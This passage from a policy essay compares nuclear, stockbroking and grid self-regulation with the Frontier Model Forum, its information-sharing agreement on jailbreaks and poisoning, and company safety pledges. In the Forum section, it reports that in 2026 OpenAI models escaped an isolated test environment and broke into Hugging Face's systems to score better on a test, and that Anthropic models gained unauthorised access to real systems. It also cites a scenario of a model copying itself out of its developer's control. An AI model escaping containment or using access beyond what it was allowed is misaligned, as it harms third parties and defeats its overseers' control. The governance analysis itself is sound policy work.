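The NRC report says that utilities kept sharing safety information after some of them began to compete, but newer nuclear companies are more guarded. In the interview with Gallier, INPO's executive said that designers of new reactors want to protect their intellectual property, and that INPO was drafting confidentiality agreements so it could talk to some of them. INPO had little contact with several companies designing very small reactors. AI developers are more like these newcomers than like the utilities of 1979, because their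 main asset is also a design that rivals would like to copy.

Airlines compete for passengers but still share reports of their mistakes. They rarely advertise themselves as safer than their rivals, and a report about a confusing runway sign reveals no commercial secrets. The law and their agreements with the FAA also protect those who report. Frontier AI companies could probably copy this arrangement more easily than peer inspection, and members of the Frontier Model Forum have begun to share some safety information.

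But even incident sharing would be harder in AI. Aircraft crashes are public, and independent federal investigators publish their causes. An AI developer may never find out that its model helped someone commit a crime, and if it does, it can often keep that quiet. CAST could begin with ten thorough accident reports written by people outside the companies involved, but an AI safety network would first need someone to write such reports.

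## Legally backed industry regulators in stockbroking and electricity

INPO gets its power indirectly, from an insurer and from a public regulator that can close a plant. Two other American industry bodies have legal power of their own. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) regulates stockbrokers, and the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes and enforces rules meant to stop the power grid from collapsing. Each is a private non-profit corporation supervised by a federal agency. Utilities followed NERC's standards voluntarily for almost forty years, so its history gives some idea of what legal force adds.

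### How brokers came to need a membership

In the 1930s the new Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) had too few staff to police the thousands of brokers who traded outside the stock exchanges. The Maloney Act of 1938 let these brokers form associations that would write and enforce rules under the SEC's supervision. William O. Douglas, then the SEC's chair, compared the government's role in self-regulation to keeping a loaded shotgun behind the door. The brokers founded the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD) in 1939.

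At first, no law required brokers to join NASD. But the Act allowed NASD to forbid its members from giving trade discounts to non-members, who then had to pay the public price and could hardly make a living by reselling. In the earlier model, this corresponds to Congress raising b, the gain from membership. From the 1960s, brokers could stay outside NASD if they accepted direct regulation by the SEC. Congress ended that option in 1983, and since then almost every firm that trades securities for the public has had to be a member. NASD became FINRA in 2007, when it merged with the regulatory arm of the New York Stock Exchange.

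FINRA had 3,184 member firms in 2025, about 6 per cent fewer than in 2021, and small firms accounted for most of the decline. FINRA lists the cost of regulation among the likely reasons, along with spending on technology and owners retiring. A firm that finds the rules too expensive can't give up its membership and keep operating as a broker, so it has to sell up or close.

### From a rule to an expulsion

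When FINRA wants a new rule, it normally files a draft with the SEC, which publishes it for comment and then approves or rejects it. The SEC can also change or delete existing rules on its own initiative.

Members fund FINRA through fees based on their revenue, staff and trading. FINRA's *Report on Use of 2025 Fine Monies* explains that the budget assumes no income from fines. The board may spend fine money only on one-off improvements to oversight or compliance, on education and training, on systems that new legal or audit requirements demand, and on rebuilding depleted reserves. This reduces FINRA's incentive to pursue whichever offences bring in the most money.

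FINRA's examiners visit every firm at least once every four years, and riskier firms more often. Its software also screens market events such as orders and trades, an average of 716 billion a day in 2024. FINRA is therefore much more likely to detect a suspicious pattern of trades than a broker who misleads a client in conversation. To detect misleading conversations, it depends heavily on customers, who sent it nearly 12,000 complaints of all kinds that year.

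A disciplinary case can go through five stages:

1. FINRA's investigators demand documents and testimony. A broker who refuses usually loses the right to work in the industry.
2. Most brokers and firms settle. If they don't, a three-person panel hears the case. Normally a FINRA employee chairs it and the other two members come from the industry.
3. The losing side can appeal to FINRA's National Adjudicatory Council. The penalty usually waits until the Council decides.
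4. The broker can then appeal to the SEC, which can uphold, change or cancel the penalty. This appeal does not suspend the penalty unless the SEC orders it.
5. The last step is a federal court of appeals.

FINRA's *Key Statistics* gives the results for five years. The fines in the table include disgorgement, which is the repayment of illegal profits.

| | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
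| New disciplinary actions | 808 | 782 | 743 | 610 | 730 |
| Fines and disgorgement ($ million) | 60.7 | 97.9 | 64.4 | 103.2 | 75.6 |
| Firms expelled | 2 | 1 | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| Firms suspended | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Individuals barred | 246 | 269 | 227 | 178 | 182 |

FINRA expels very few firms, but it expels some every year, unlike INPO and Responsible Care. It bars far more people than it expels firms. A bar ends a broker's career without putting colleagues out of work or leaving customers without a firm, so a regulator can use it more freely. The chemical and nuclear power industries had no equivalent penalty for their executives.

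FINRA's fines look less impressive. They totaled $74.2 million in 2025, or about $23,000 per member. InvestmentNews' *FINRA last year continued its decline in regulatory actions against broker-dealers* reports only ten fines of $1 million or more that year, down from 15 in 2024. Two of the ten were at least $5 million. A large bank can easily pay such amounts, so it may remain a member and still cheat, like the company that faced the smaller fine in the earlier model.

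The economists Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru used FINRA's public database of brokers to study misconduct between 2005 and 2015. About 7 per cent of financial advisers had a record of misconduct, and roughly a third of those were repeat offenders. About half of advisers lost their jobs after misconduct, but many soon found work at another firm in the industry. Compulsory membership has not driven out every bad broker, but it produced the records that let outsiders measure the problem, as the federal database of toxic releases did for the chemical industry.

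### The even-eighths scandal

NASD's worst failure involved Nasdaq, the electronic stock market it owned. Dealers called market makers quoted one price to buy a share and a higher price to sell it, and kept the difference, known as the spread. Prices moved in steps of an eighth of a dollar, or 12.5 cents. If the dealers were competing, their quotes should have used all the eighths.

In 1994 the finance professors William Christie and Paul Schultz published a study of 100 heavily traded Nasdaq stocks. For 70 of them, dealers almost never quoted a price ending in an odd eighth, such as 1/8 or 3/8. The narrowest possible spread was therefore 25 cents instead of 12.5, which could cost an investor who bought and then sold 1,000 shares an extra $125. Odd eighths were common in similar stocks on the older exchanges. Christie and Schultz suspected that the dealers were tacitly colluding. Newspapers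 reported the study in late May, and almost at once dealers in Microsoft, Cisco and Amgen began to use odd eighths, a change so sudden that it is hard to think of an innocent reason for it. Spreads in those stocks fell by nearly half.

The SEC investigated for more than 18 months and said its staff had reviewed thousands of hours of taped conversations and hundreds of thousands of pages of documents. It concluded that market makers had widely followed the even-eighths convention and that natural economic forces did not explain it. It also found that NASD had failed for some time to look into the convention properly and had been lax about two basic rules, which required market makers to honour the prices they quoted and to report their trades. In August 1996, the SEC (1996) announced that it had censured NASD, which neither admitted nor denied the findings.

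Peer pressure among the dealers had worked very well, but it kept spreads wide. Traders who quoted a narrower spread could expect angry phone calls from rivals, and some rivals refused to deal with them. NASD's members had the expertise and daily contact that are supposed to make self-regulation effective, and they used both against their customers. The SEC had supervised NASD for over fifty years and had not stopped the practice either, which two academics exposed using public price data.

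But once the SEC knew, it could force changes that a voluntary association might have refused. NASD moved its regulatory work into a separate subsidiary, as a committee led by former senator Warren Rudman had recommended. It promised to spend an extra $100 million on enforcement over five years and gave at least half of its board seats to people from outside the industry. FINRA's rules still require public board members to outnumber those from the industry.

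It is hard to tell how much the new board helped. In 1997 the SEC also began requiring market makers to display customers' orders that offered a better price, which forced dealers to compete with their own customers. The Justice Department had also sued the dealers, and investors recovered about $1 billion from them in a class action. Spreads narrowed further after 1996, but the new trading rules probably contributed more to this than the change in NASD's board.

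### The constitutional challenge

FINRA does much of what a government agency does but presents itself as a private body, which protects it from several legal requirements. For example, courts have generally not let brokers invoke the constitutional right against self-incrimination to refuse FINRA's questions, because that right limits only the government. The New Civil Liberties Alliance, which litigates against federal agencies, argues in its press release *NCLA Asks Fourth Circuit to Shutter FINRA’s Illegal ‘Private’ Enforcement Regime* (2026) that FINRA can't be both public and private.

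Brokers have raised three main objections to FINRA. The first is that it violates the private nondelegation doctrine, which bars Congress from giving government power to a private body unless a public agency closely supervises it. The second is that FINRA chooses its own officials, while the Appointments Clause requires the president, a court or the head of a department to appoint officials who exercise significant federal power. The third is based on *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), in which the Supreme Court held that the SEC must go before a jury when it seeks fines for securities fraud. Brokers say the same rule should apply to FINRA's fines.

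The leading case involves Alpine Securities, a firm in Salt Lake City. In March 2022 a FINRA panel found that it had misused customers' money and charged them unfair prices. FINRA ordered Alpine to stop, to repay more than $2.3 million and to leave the industry. While Alpine's internal appeal was pending, FINRA accused it of more than 35,000 violations of the order to stop and started a faster proceeding to expel it at once.

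Alpine had already sued. In November 2024 the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit ruled that FINRA probably could not expel a firm in this way before the SEC had reviewed the decision. Expulsion would have put Alpine out of business, so a successful appeal afterwards would have come too late. The court did not stop FINRA from investigating, fining or holding hearings. One judge, Justin Walker, would have gone further, because the SEC does not control FINRA's investigations and prosecutions while they are under way.

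FINRA then changed its rules so that the SEC reviews any fast-track expulsion before it takes effect. Alpine asked the Supreme Court to consider the wider questions. Venable's *Supreme Court Denies Certiorari to Decide FINRA Authority* (2025) reports that the Justice Department called this an especially poor case for deciding them, since Alpine had already won on delegation. The Court declined to hear the case in June 2025.

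In April 2026 district judge Beryl Howell dismissed Alpine's remaining claims. According to AltsWire's *Court Dismisses Alpine’s Constitutional Challenge to FINRA Authority*, she ruled for FINRA on seven of eight counts, holding that FINRA is a private body and that the SEC supervises it sufficiently. Alpine would have to take the eighth count, which concerned jury trials, directly to an appeals court, according to Bloomberg Law's *Finra Gets Brokers’ Challenge to Enforcement Power Tossed* (2026). One of Alpine's lawyers told Financial Planning that Alpine would appeal (*Alpine to appeal latest defeat in challenge of FINRA's constitutionality*).

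Other judges have been less friendly to FINRA. A month before Howell's ruling, a federal judge in North Carolina called Walker's entire opinion persuasive. The judge still dismissed the case, because the broker, Frank Black, could by then raise his objections in the Fourth Circuit Court of Appeals.

*Frank Black v. SEC* (US District Court for the Western District of North Carolina, 2026) also shows how slow the SEC's supervision can be. FINRA charged Black in 2015, and its panel fined him and his firm $243,000 and banned him for life. He appealed to the SEC in May 2019 and waited more than four and a half years, with the ban in force. The SEC then lifted the ban and cut what remained of the fines to $73,500, partly because FINRA had handed over evidence late. An innocent broker can lose years of work if a slow review comes after the penalty, but requiring the review first may leave a dangerous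 firm in business.

The jury question is also open. According to *NCLA Seeks Sixth Circuit Rehearing of Jury-Trial Challenge Against SEC and FINRA* (New Civil Liberties Alliance, 2026), most of a Sixth Circuit panel accepted that the SEC had probably violated the right to a jury trial of Eric Smith, whom the NCLA represents. The panel held that it could do nothing because Smith had not first complained to the SEC. *6th Circ. Won't Rehear Mark Cuban-Backed FINRA Challenge* (Bantz, 2026) reports that the court refused a rehearing in July. *Justices Urged To Hear Case Targeting FINRA Enforcement* (Corso, 2026) reports that the Supreme Court received a petition in October arguing that taking such objections to the SEC first is futile.

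FINRA therefore keeps nearly all its powers for now, but its position is less secure than it was in 2022. A similar body for AI would face the same objections. Its position would be stronger if a public agency had to approve its most severe penalties before they took effect and had enough staff to decide quickly.

### Electricity before the 2003 blackout

In November 1965 a blackout cut power to about 30 million people in the north-eastern United States and Canada. Utilities founded NERC in 1968 to prevent another. One of its central rules required operators to run the grid so that it could withstand the sudden loss of any single major line or power station. After such a loss, they had 30 minutes to make the grid able to withstand another.

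NERC could not fine anyone who broke its rules. It relied on peer pressure and on the danger that a careless utility poses to its neighbours. This approach was more plausible while utilities were regional monopolies. In the 1990s federal regulators opened the wholesale market to competition, and a utility that paid for spare capacity or tree-trimming might then face rivals that did not. By the end of the decade NERC was asking Congress to make its standards compulsory, but the legislation stalled.

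On 14 August 2003, the alarm software failed in the control room of FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility, and the operators did not notice. Over the next hour and a half, three of its high-voltage lines sagged into trees that the company had let grow too tall. Each failure pushed more current onto the remaining lines. Shortly after four o'clock the overload spread beyond Ohio, and within minutes about 50 million people in eight states and Ontario had lost power.

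A joint American and Canadian task force reported in April 2004 that several breaches of NERC's rules had contributed to the blackout. FirstEnergy had failed to return its system to a safe state within 30 minutes of losing the first line, warn its neighbours, use its analysis tools properly or train its operators well enough. The regional coordinator overseeing FirstEnergy had relied on out-of-date information. The task force thought that operators could have prevented the wider blackout, which eventually cut off more than 60,000 megawatts of demand, by deliberately cutting off about 1,500 megawatts around Cleveland and Akron.

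The task force also compared the event with earlier blackouts and found the same failings, including overgrown trees, poor training and operators who could not see what was happening. Earlier investigators had recommended remedies that utilities often did not adopt. The task force's first recommendation was for governments to make reliability standards mandatory, with penalties for breaking them.

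### How the standards became enforceable

Congress provided for compulsory grid standards in the Energy Policy Act of 2005. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates interstate electricity, chose NERC as the official standard-setter in 2006, and the first compulsory standards took effect in June 2007. They apply to every owner, operator and user of the high-voltage grid, whether or not it is a member of NERC, so a utility cannot escape them by resigning. Under FINRA's arrangement, by contrast, the law requires companies to join, and membership binds them to its rules.

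The industry still writes the standards. A drafting team publishes a proposal, answers comments and puts it to a vote. The voters belong to about ten groups, such as transmission owners, generators, large customers and small customers. At least three-quarters of those registered for the ballot must take part, and the proposal needs two-thirds of a weighted vote to pass. Each group with ten or more voters gets one vote, split in proportion to how its members vote, so a larger group can't outvote a smaller one just by having more members. If 60 of 100 generators and 9 of 10 large customers vote yes, the generators contribute 0.6 of a vote and the customers 0.9.

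After the ballot, an independent board and then FERC must approve the standard. FERC can't write one itself, but it can send a weak standard back or order NERC to deal with a problem. After gunmen damaged 17 transformers at a California substation in 2013, FERC gave NERC 90 days to propose a physical security standard, and NERC met the deadline. Most standards take much longer, since the companies voting on them must pay to comply.

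Six regional bodies check compliance for NERC. They audit the most important grid operators about every three years and the others according to risk, and they encourage companies to report their own breaches in return for lighter treatment. Companies usually have to correct minor breaches but pay no fine. For serious breaches, the law originally allowed fines of up to $1 million per breach per day, and that limit has since risen with inflation. NERC must notify FERC of each penalty at least 30 days before it takes effect, and FERC can intervene. Judges who worry about private enforcers should find this oversight easier to accept than FINRA's old fast-track expulsions.

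Some penalties have been large. Florida Power & Light agreed to pay $25 million after a 2008 blackout. In 2019 an unnamed company, which reporters identified as Duke Energy, agreed to pay $10 million for 127 breaches of the cybersecurity standards. In 2020 FERC and NERC stopped publishing details of cybersecurity breaches because they might help an attacker, so the public can no longer judge how strictly NERC enforces some of its most important rules. A regulator of frontier AI would have similar reasons for secrecy, and would need an outside body with access to confidential information to check its work.

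### Whether the grid became more reliable

North America has not had a blackout on the scale of 2003 since the standards became compulsory. That is encouraging but weak evidence that the standards work. Between 1965 and 2007 the continent had two blackouts that affected at least 30 million people. If such blackouts continued to occur at random at that rate, there would be about a 40 per cent chance of none in the following 19 years.

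The evidence is better for specific tasks. Utilities must now keep trees away from major lines and report any power cut that a growing tree causes, and such cuts have become rare. Operators must be certified, and control rooms must have working tools for monitoring the grid. Auditors can check compliance with all of these rules fairly easily, which probably helps the rules work.

A blackout in September 2011 showed the limits of this system. A switching error in Arizona shut down a major line, and 11 minutes later 2.7 million customers in Arizona, southern California and Mexico had no power. Investigators from FERC and NERC found that operators had not prepared for losing that line and could not see enough of their neighbours' systems, much as in the 2003 blackout. The largest penalty, $16 million, went to the regional body that coordinated the western grid, which had also been responsible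 for auditing utilities' compliance. It later split the two jobs.

Cold-weather rules for power stations allow a more direct comparison between advice and law. After a freeze in February 2011 shut down power stations in Texas and the south-west, FERC and NERC recommended that generators protect their equipment, but did not require it. In February 2021 a worse freeze shut down many power stations again. More than 4 million homes and businesses in Texas lost power, and the state counted 246 deaths from the storm. NERC had the legal power to punish utilities throughout the decade between the two freezes, but it had no binding cold-weather standard to enforce. Its first compulsory standards for cold weather took effect in 2023.

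Several other things changed at about the same time as the law. The 2003 blackout prompted utilities to start trimming trees and retraining staff well before 2007. Federal grants after the 2008 financial crisis helped pay for sensors that measure the state of the grid many times a second. Demand for electricity also stopped growing for more than a decade, which left more spare capacity. But extreme weather and the spread of wind and solar power made the grid harder to run, so reliability could have stayed flat even if the standards helped. Most power cuts start on local lines that NERC's standards don't cover, so the outages customers experience are also a poor measure of the law's effect.

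Legally binding standards probably made utilities more careful about things an auditor can check. They plausibly also made large blackouts less likely, but no one has clearly shown this. The evidence that voluntary standards were inadequate is stronger, because investigators kept finding the same breaches for decades.

### What Brookings and RAND propose for AI

Brookings' *With AI, we need both competition and safety* (2024) cites FINRA and NERC as precedents for enforceable AI safety standards. It proposes a supervised process in which companies and civil society write the standards, market rewards for companies that exceed them, and continuing oversight with penalties. It also recommends that competition authorities declare cooperation on safety lawful, as they did in 2014 for sharing information about cyberthreats. Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), in *Governance Approaches to Securing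 Frontier AI*, a RAND report based partly on seven American security regimes, compare four options for protecting AI models. They expect government-enforced standards to achieve the most security at the highest cost to industry. They rate industry consortium certification as medium to low on both security and likely compliance, because companies could choose not to take part. FINRA and NERC fall between these two options, since the industry writes much of the rulebook but no company can opt out.

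## The Frontier Model Forum

Most leading American developers of frontier AI belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body with none of the legal power of FINRA or NERC. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. These six were still the only members in May 2026. Elon Musk's xAI does not belong, nor does any Chinese developer.

### Members, board and budget

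To join, a company must be able to develop frontier models or deploy them at scale. The Frontier Model Forum's *Our mission* defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model that outperforms all others that have been in wide use for at least twelve months. A company can therefore qualify while trailing the leaders by several months. The founders' original definition, in Google's *Frontier Model Forum*, covered only models more capable than the best in existence, so very few companies would have qualified.

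The Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* listed further conditions in 2024. An applicant had to acknowledge publicly that frontier models pose risks, publish guidelines for managing them, and support safety research, including outside evaluations. It needed a review process that could delay or suspend a model's release. It also had to take part in the Forum's work and help fund it for at least three years. None of these conditions sets a level of risk at which a member must withhold a model.

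The board has one representative from each member, and the Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) lists four of the six in policy, public affairs or global affairs jobs. The utility executives on INPO's board can order changes at their own plants, whereas a head of policy usually can't stop a model's release. The Forum's board is therefore probably better placed to agree on documents than to change what engineers do.

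Outsiders have no seat on the Frontier Model Forum's board. At the launch, the Forum's *Our purpose* promised an advisory board of people from a range of backgrounds "over the coming months". A 2024 version of the Forum's *Our mission* still said that a global advisory board would inform its work, but the current version mentions only the executive director and the member companies' own board.

Members' fees fund the Forum, which had operating revenue of $2 million in the 2024 financial year and $3 million in 2025. Six equal shares of the 2025 revenue would be $500,000 each, but the annual report does not list the actual fees or the number of staff. INPO's budget is more than 35 times as large as the Forum's. The Forum can afford to hold meetings and draft guidance, but not to send teams of inspectors to its members for weeks at a time.

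### The AI Safety Fund

The Forum also supports research through the AI Safety Fund, a $12 million programme that began in late 2023. The money came from the four founding companies, three foundations and the investor Jaan Tallinn. In its first round the fund gave $4 million to 12 recipients, and in November 2025 the Forum awarded more than $5.2 million to another 11.

One grant paid for the Virology Capabilities Test, which the biosecurity organisation SecureBio developed. It has 322 questions, many with photographs or microscope images, about practical problems in work with viruses. A model that answers them well might be able to help someone solve such problems in a laboratory. Companies, regulators and academics can use the test. Another recipient, Nemesys Insights, wrote about 1,000 prompts on bacterial weapons, but was delaying publication while reviewers checked whether the material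 was itself dangerous.

These tests are useful to every developer and cost the members little, much like the better machines that Sematech's members paid for. The fund has become less independent, though. The Meridian Institute, a separate non-profit, ran the fund until announcing in June 2025 that the institute would close. The Forum then took over. An association of AI companies now chooses which researchers get money to test those companies' models, and researchers who hope for another grant have some reason not to embarrass the companies.

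### The information-sharing agreement

In March 2025 all six members signed an agreement to share information about the risks of frontier AI. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* explains that members' experts and lawyers had spent the previous year working out its scope and legal protections. It covers three kinds of information:

- Vulnerabilities are flaws that could make a model unsafe. They include jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting a model to do things its developer has tried to block, and the poisoning of training data.
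- Threats are attempts to get into a model or manipulate it without permission. Members can share what they know about the attackers and their methods.
- Capabilities of concern are abilities that could cause harm on a large scale, such as helping to make a biological weapon, carrying out cyberattacks or acting autonomously.

Suppose that engineers at Microsoft find a jailbreak that also works on other companies' models. The process would go roughly as follows:

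1. Microsoft decides whether to tell anyone. The agreement makes sharing legally safer, but the Forum describes it as voluntary and has announced no duty to pass on a particular finding.
2. If Microsoft wants to share the jailbreak, it must check that it falls under one of the three headings. This one is a vulnerability.
3. Microsoft sends the details through a confidential system, which the Forum designed to protect trade secrets and comply with competition law.
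4. Only other members can receive them. Smaller developers, universities and governments can't.
5. The recipients may use the information only for nine safety purposes, which the Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists. They could use the jailbreak to test their own models or improve their filters, for example, but not to make a product more capable.

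In February 2026 the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reported on the first year of its members' information-sharing agreement. Members had exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols, and had used them to make their models safer. The Forum had also used the agreement to develop guidance and test data for prompts that could serve either legitimate research or an attack.

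The report omits how many items members exchanged, which companies contributed, and what any of them changed as a result. One company may have supplied nearly everything while the other five only read it. The Forum could publish such totals without revealing any jailbreaks.

The founders wanted the Forum to share information with governments and other interested parties as well as among its members, but after almost three years only members took part. Aviation's system for pooling safety data has government and union representatives on its board. The Forum says it plans to include other frontier AI companies first and is exploring what it could share with governments.

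### The exchange on Chinese copying

The Forum's best-known use so far is to combat model copying. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (April 2026) reported, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, that the three companies were using the Forum to share information about Chinese competitors. The companies wanted to detect "adversarial distillation", in which a developer sends a rival's model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers.

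Just Security reports that Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold over 16 million exchanges with its model Claude. That is an average of nearly 700 exchanges per account, which might not look suspicious for a busy customer. If several American companies share information, they have a better chance of recognising the same operation.

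Fraudulent accounts fit the agreement's definition of a threat fairly well, and stopping them has a safety rationale because a copied model may lack the original's safeguards. But the companies also had an obvious commercial reason to act, since competitors were cheaply getting what they had spent heavily to develop. Built In's *America’s Biggest AI Players Are Teaming Up to Block Chinese Model Theft* warns that such alliances could let a few companies protect their products and strengthen their competitive position at everyone else's expense.

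Members probably share most readily what protects their own business. Information about copying helps both the company that sends it and those that receive it. The incentive to share jailbreaks is slightly weaker, but a member that shares them can expect others to do the same, and a scandal at one company hurts the rest. But a company that reports a dangerous capability in its own model tells its rivals what it has built and may attract a regulator's attention. The examples in the February report were vulnerabilities, jailbreaks and safety protocols, with no mention of a member disclosing a new capability of concern.

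This evidence is limited because the exchanges are confidential and journalists are more likely to hear about a dispute with China than about a test for bioweapons knowledge. But Sematech and Responsible Care also seem to have worked best where cooperation saved their members money.

### Sharing, reporting and responding

The Forum's brief of May 2026 separates three activities that people often confuse.

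| | Information sharing | Incident reporting | Incident response |
|---|---|---|---|
| When it happens | Continuously | Within a set time after an incident | As soon as someone identifies an incident |
| Who takes part | Companies, researchers and governments, in all directions | A company notifies an authority | The company's own teams, those affected and outside specialists |
| Purpose | To learn and prevent harm | To let the authority oversee safety | To contain and repair the damage |

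Companies usually share information with each other voluntarily, but they usually report it to a regulator because a law or an order requires them to. The distinction matters most for near misses, because a developer might tell nobody about one if telling other companies meant also having to report it to a regulator. The Forum therefore recommends keeping sharing separate from reporting, as aviation does to some extent by protecting pilots who report their own mistakes. It also recommends narrow definitions of a reportable incident and deadlines that allow time for analysis.

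This advice is reasonable, since a regulator that receives thousands of trivial reports could miss an important one. It also suits the Forum's members, who would have less to report and more time to report it. The Forum says it doesn't lobby, but its *Publications* include five responses to government consultations and testimony to a congressional subcommittee in June 2026. Legislators should treat its advice on reporting as coming from the companies that would have to report.

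### The incidents of summer 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from an isolated environment during a test of their hacking ability. They then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, apparently to do better on the test. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems.

These events involved offensive hacking and autonomous behaviour, which the agreement gives as examples of capabilities of concern. But the Forum's list of publications contains nothing about the events. In its July account of the response, OpenAI (2026) names the security company CrowdStrike and the research organisations METR and Redwood Research, but not the Forum. Members may have exchanged warnings privately through the Forum, but there is no public sign that they did.

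OpenAI's public disclosure served some of the purposes one might expect of a safety network. Anthropic says in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that the disclosure prompted its own investigation. It later used details OpenAI had published to build simulations for testing its models. Publication also helped people outside the Forum, including Hugging Face, which could not have received a warning under the agreement.

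Anthropic then asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to follow security practices, including checking before each test that the environment has no unintended route to the internet. This rule applies only to Anthropic's partners, and Anthropic can enforce it by withholding its models. A common rule for all six members would protect more people, and the Forum seems well able to draft one.

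### What happens to a member that ignores the Forum

The Forum published a brief on security practices for AI agents in June, weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. Outsiders can't tell whether any member was following it, because the Forum has published no assessments of its members. Its published criteria include no penalty for ignoring a recommended practice and no procedure for expelling a member. It listed the same six companies as members in May 2026 as in 2024, so none appears to have left or been expelled by then.

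In the earlier model, this means the chance of detection and the penalty are both close to zero. A company would also lose little by resigning. It might still owe the rest of its three years' funding, but it could go on training and selling models as before.

Members would also lose access to the shared information if they left, so the Forum could sanction a careless member by suspending it from the exchange until it improved. But a company that no longer hears about new jailbreaks will probably have less safe models, and the public would bear part of the risk. The other members would therefore have good reason to hesitate before threatening suspension.

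### What the Forum can do without penalties

One argument for the Forum is that it builds trust between safety teams at competing companies, who now have a legal way to talk to one another and some experience of doing so. The agreement came 20 months after the Forum's founding, so companies that waited for a crisis before starting would have begun too late.

The Forum also works fairly quickly. Between October 2023 and July 2026 it published 18 issue briefs and five technical reports, on subjects from biological tests to the security of AI agents. Four of the technical reports, all published within four months in 2025, explained how to put company safety frameworks into practice. Members did not have to wait for a regulator to approve the reports.

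The Frontier Model Forum's latest project deals with jailbreaks that could help hackers. *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats* proposes scoring each jailbreak on four things: how much capability it adds, how wide a range of tasks it opens up, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to discover. Companies could then fix the most dangerous ones first. The Forum will test whether different assessors reach similar ratings, and the public can comment until 21 December 2026. Executives from five members praised the framework in the announcement. Nobody from Meta did, but that doesn't show that Meta has left the Forum or objects to the framework.

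A dispute in June had shown why such a scale might help. Anthropic's model Fable had become unavailable, and Amazon had reportedly found a jailbreak. A week later, according to Transformer's *Is Fable the wakeup call DC needed?*, it was still unclear whether the flaw was severe or was a jailbreak at all. Anthropic and Amazon both belong to the Forum. Its announcement does not mention the dispute, but a common scale would at least have given the two companies and the government the same terms for describing the problem.

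Shared definitions could also become a basis for law. In May 2025, for example, the Forum described an emerging agreement among developers on when a model's biological abilities call for further assessment or stronger safeguards. A legislature or a new body such as the planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI could adopt such a threshold instead of developing its own. The danger is that members will agree on what they already do, and that their current practice will then become the legal standard. An independent panel that reviewed the drafts would reduce this risk, which is one reason the missing advisory board matters.

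### Exchanging plans before a crisis

Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, points out that developers' safety policies describe in detail how each company will prevent a disaster, but contain little about how companies, cloud providers and governments would act together if prevention failed. These groups might first discuss this seriously in the middle of a crisis. The Forum has not publicly taken on the task of planning a joint response.

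Uncertainty about what others will do can stop everyone from acting. Suppose three developers discover a danger they can avert only if all three pause. Pausing costs each company $30 million, and avoiding the disaster is worth $100 million to each. If a company thinks each rival has an even chance of pausing, it sees a 25 per cent chance that both will. Its expected benefit from pausing is then $25 million, which is less than the cost, so it carries on. If it is 90 per cent sure of each rival, the chance rises to 81 per cent and the expected benefit to $81 million, so pausing is worthwhile. Mengesha cites experiments on climate cooperation in which people invested much less in avoiding a catastrophe when they did not know the threshold that would trigger it.

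The paper proposes a Scenario Response Registry, which a public authority would run:

1. An independent panel with rotating members chooses scenarios. In one possible example, a model copies itself out of its developer's control but fails to improve itself, so nobody is sure how dangerous it is.
2. Developers, cloud providers, operators of critical infrastructure and government agencies each file a plan. It states what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they have set aside.
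3. The authority compares the plans and looks for gaps and conflicts. Two companies might each expect the other to warn the power grid, for instance.
4. Drills and real incidents show where the scenarios need changing.

Companies have reasons to refuse to write precise plans, which limit what their managers can do later and show rivals how they would behave under pressure. Mengesha therefore suggests rewarding good plans with lighter regulation, access to public computing power or government contracts. A company could also post a bond that it would lose if it failed to act when its own trigger was met, which would add a real penalty that the Forum lacks.

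Mengesha admits that companies might file plans they can't carry out or don't intend to, and that everyone might mistake having plans on file for being ready. Companies or officials could also influence the choice of scenarios to suit themselves. The paper argues that an imperfect registry now would be better than a perfect one later. That seems right if the participants hold regular drills, because a drill can reveal that a company has nobody available to carry out its plan. Without drills or bonds, there would be little beyond the companies' word to back up the plans.

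A small version would need only a set of scenarios, willing participants, a body to review the plans and regular exercises. Mengesha mentions groups of AI developers as a possible starting point, without naming the Forum. The Forum already has a confidential channel, and three of its members, Amazon, Google and Microsoft, are major cloud providers. To host the exercises, it would have to admit government agencies and infrastructure operators and let someone other than its members choose the scenarios. Its lawyers would also have to check that exchanging plans to withdraw products did not break competition law.

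## Company pledges to governments, from 2023 to the 2026 White House accord

All six members of the Frontier Model Forum have also made safety promises directly to governments. A government can collect such promises in weeks, while passing a law usually takes years. But a company can break a voluntary promise, and a government with no power to inspect the company may not find out.

### The 2023 and 2024 commitments

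In July 2023 the Biden White House announced eight voluntary commitments by seven companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more companies, including IBM and Nvidia, signed in September, and Apple signed in July 2024. The companies promised to:

- test their models for dangerous abilities, with some help from outsiders
- share information about risks with other companies and governments
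- protect model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model
- reward outsiders who report flaws
- help people recognise AI-generated images and sound
- report publicly on what their models can and can't do
- study the risks that AI poses to society
- use AI on problems such as climate change and cancer, and help people learn about it.

They intended to keep these promises until regulations covered the same issues.

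At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, made a more demanding promise. Each would publish a safety framework defining the level of risk it considered intolerable, and would not develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below that level. But each company set its own level, and some missed the February 2025 deadline for publishing and faced no penalty.

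### How companies scored on the 2023 promises

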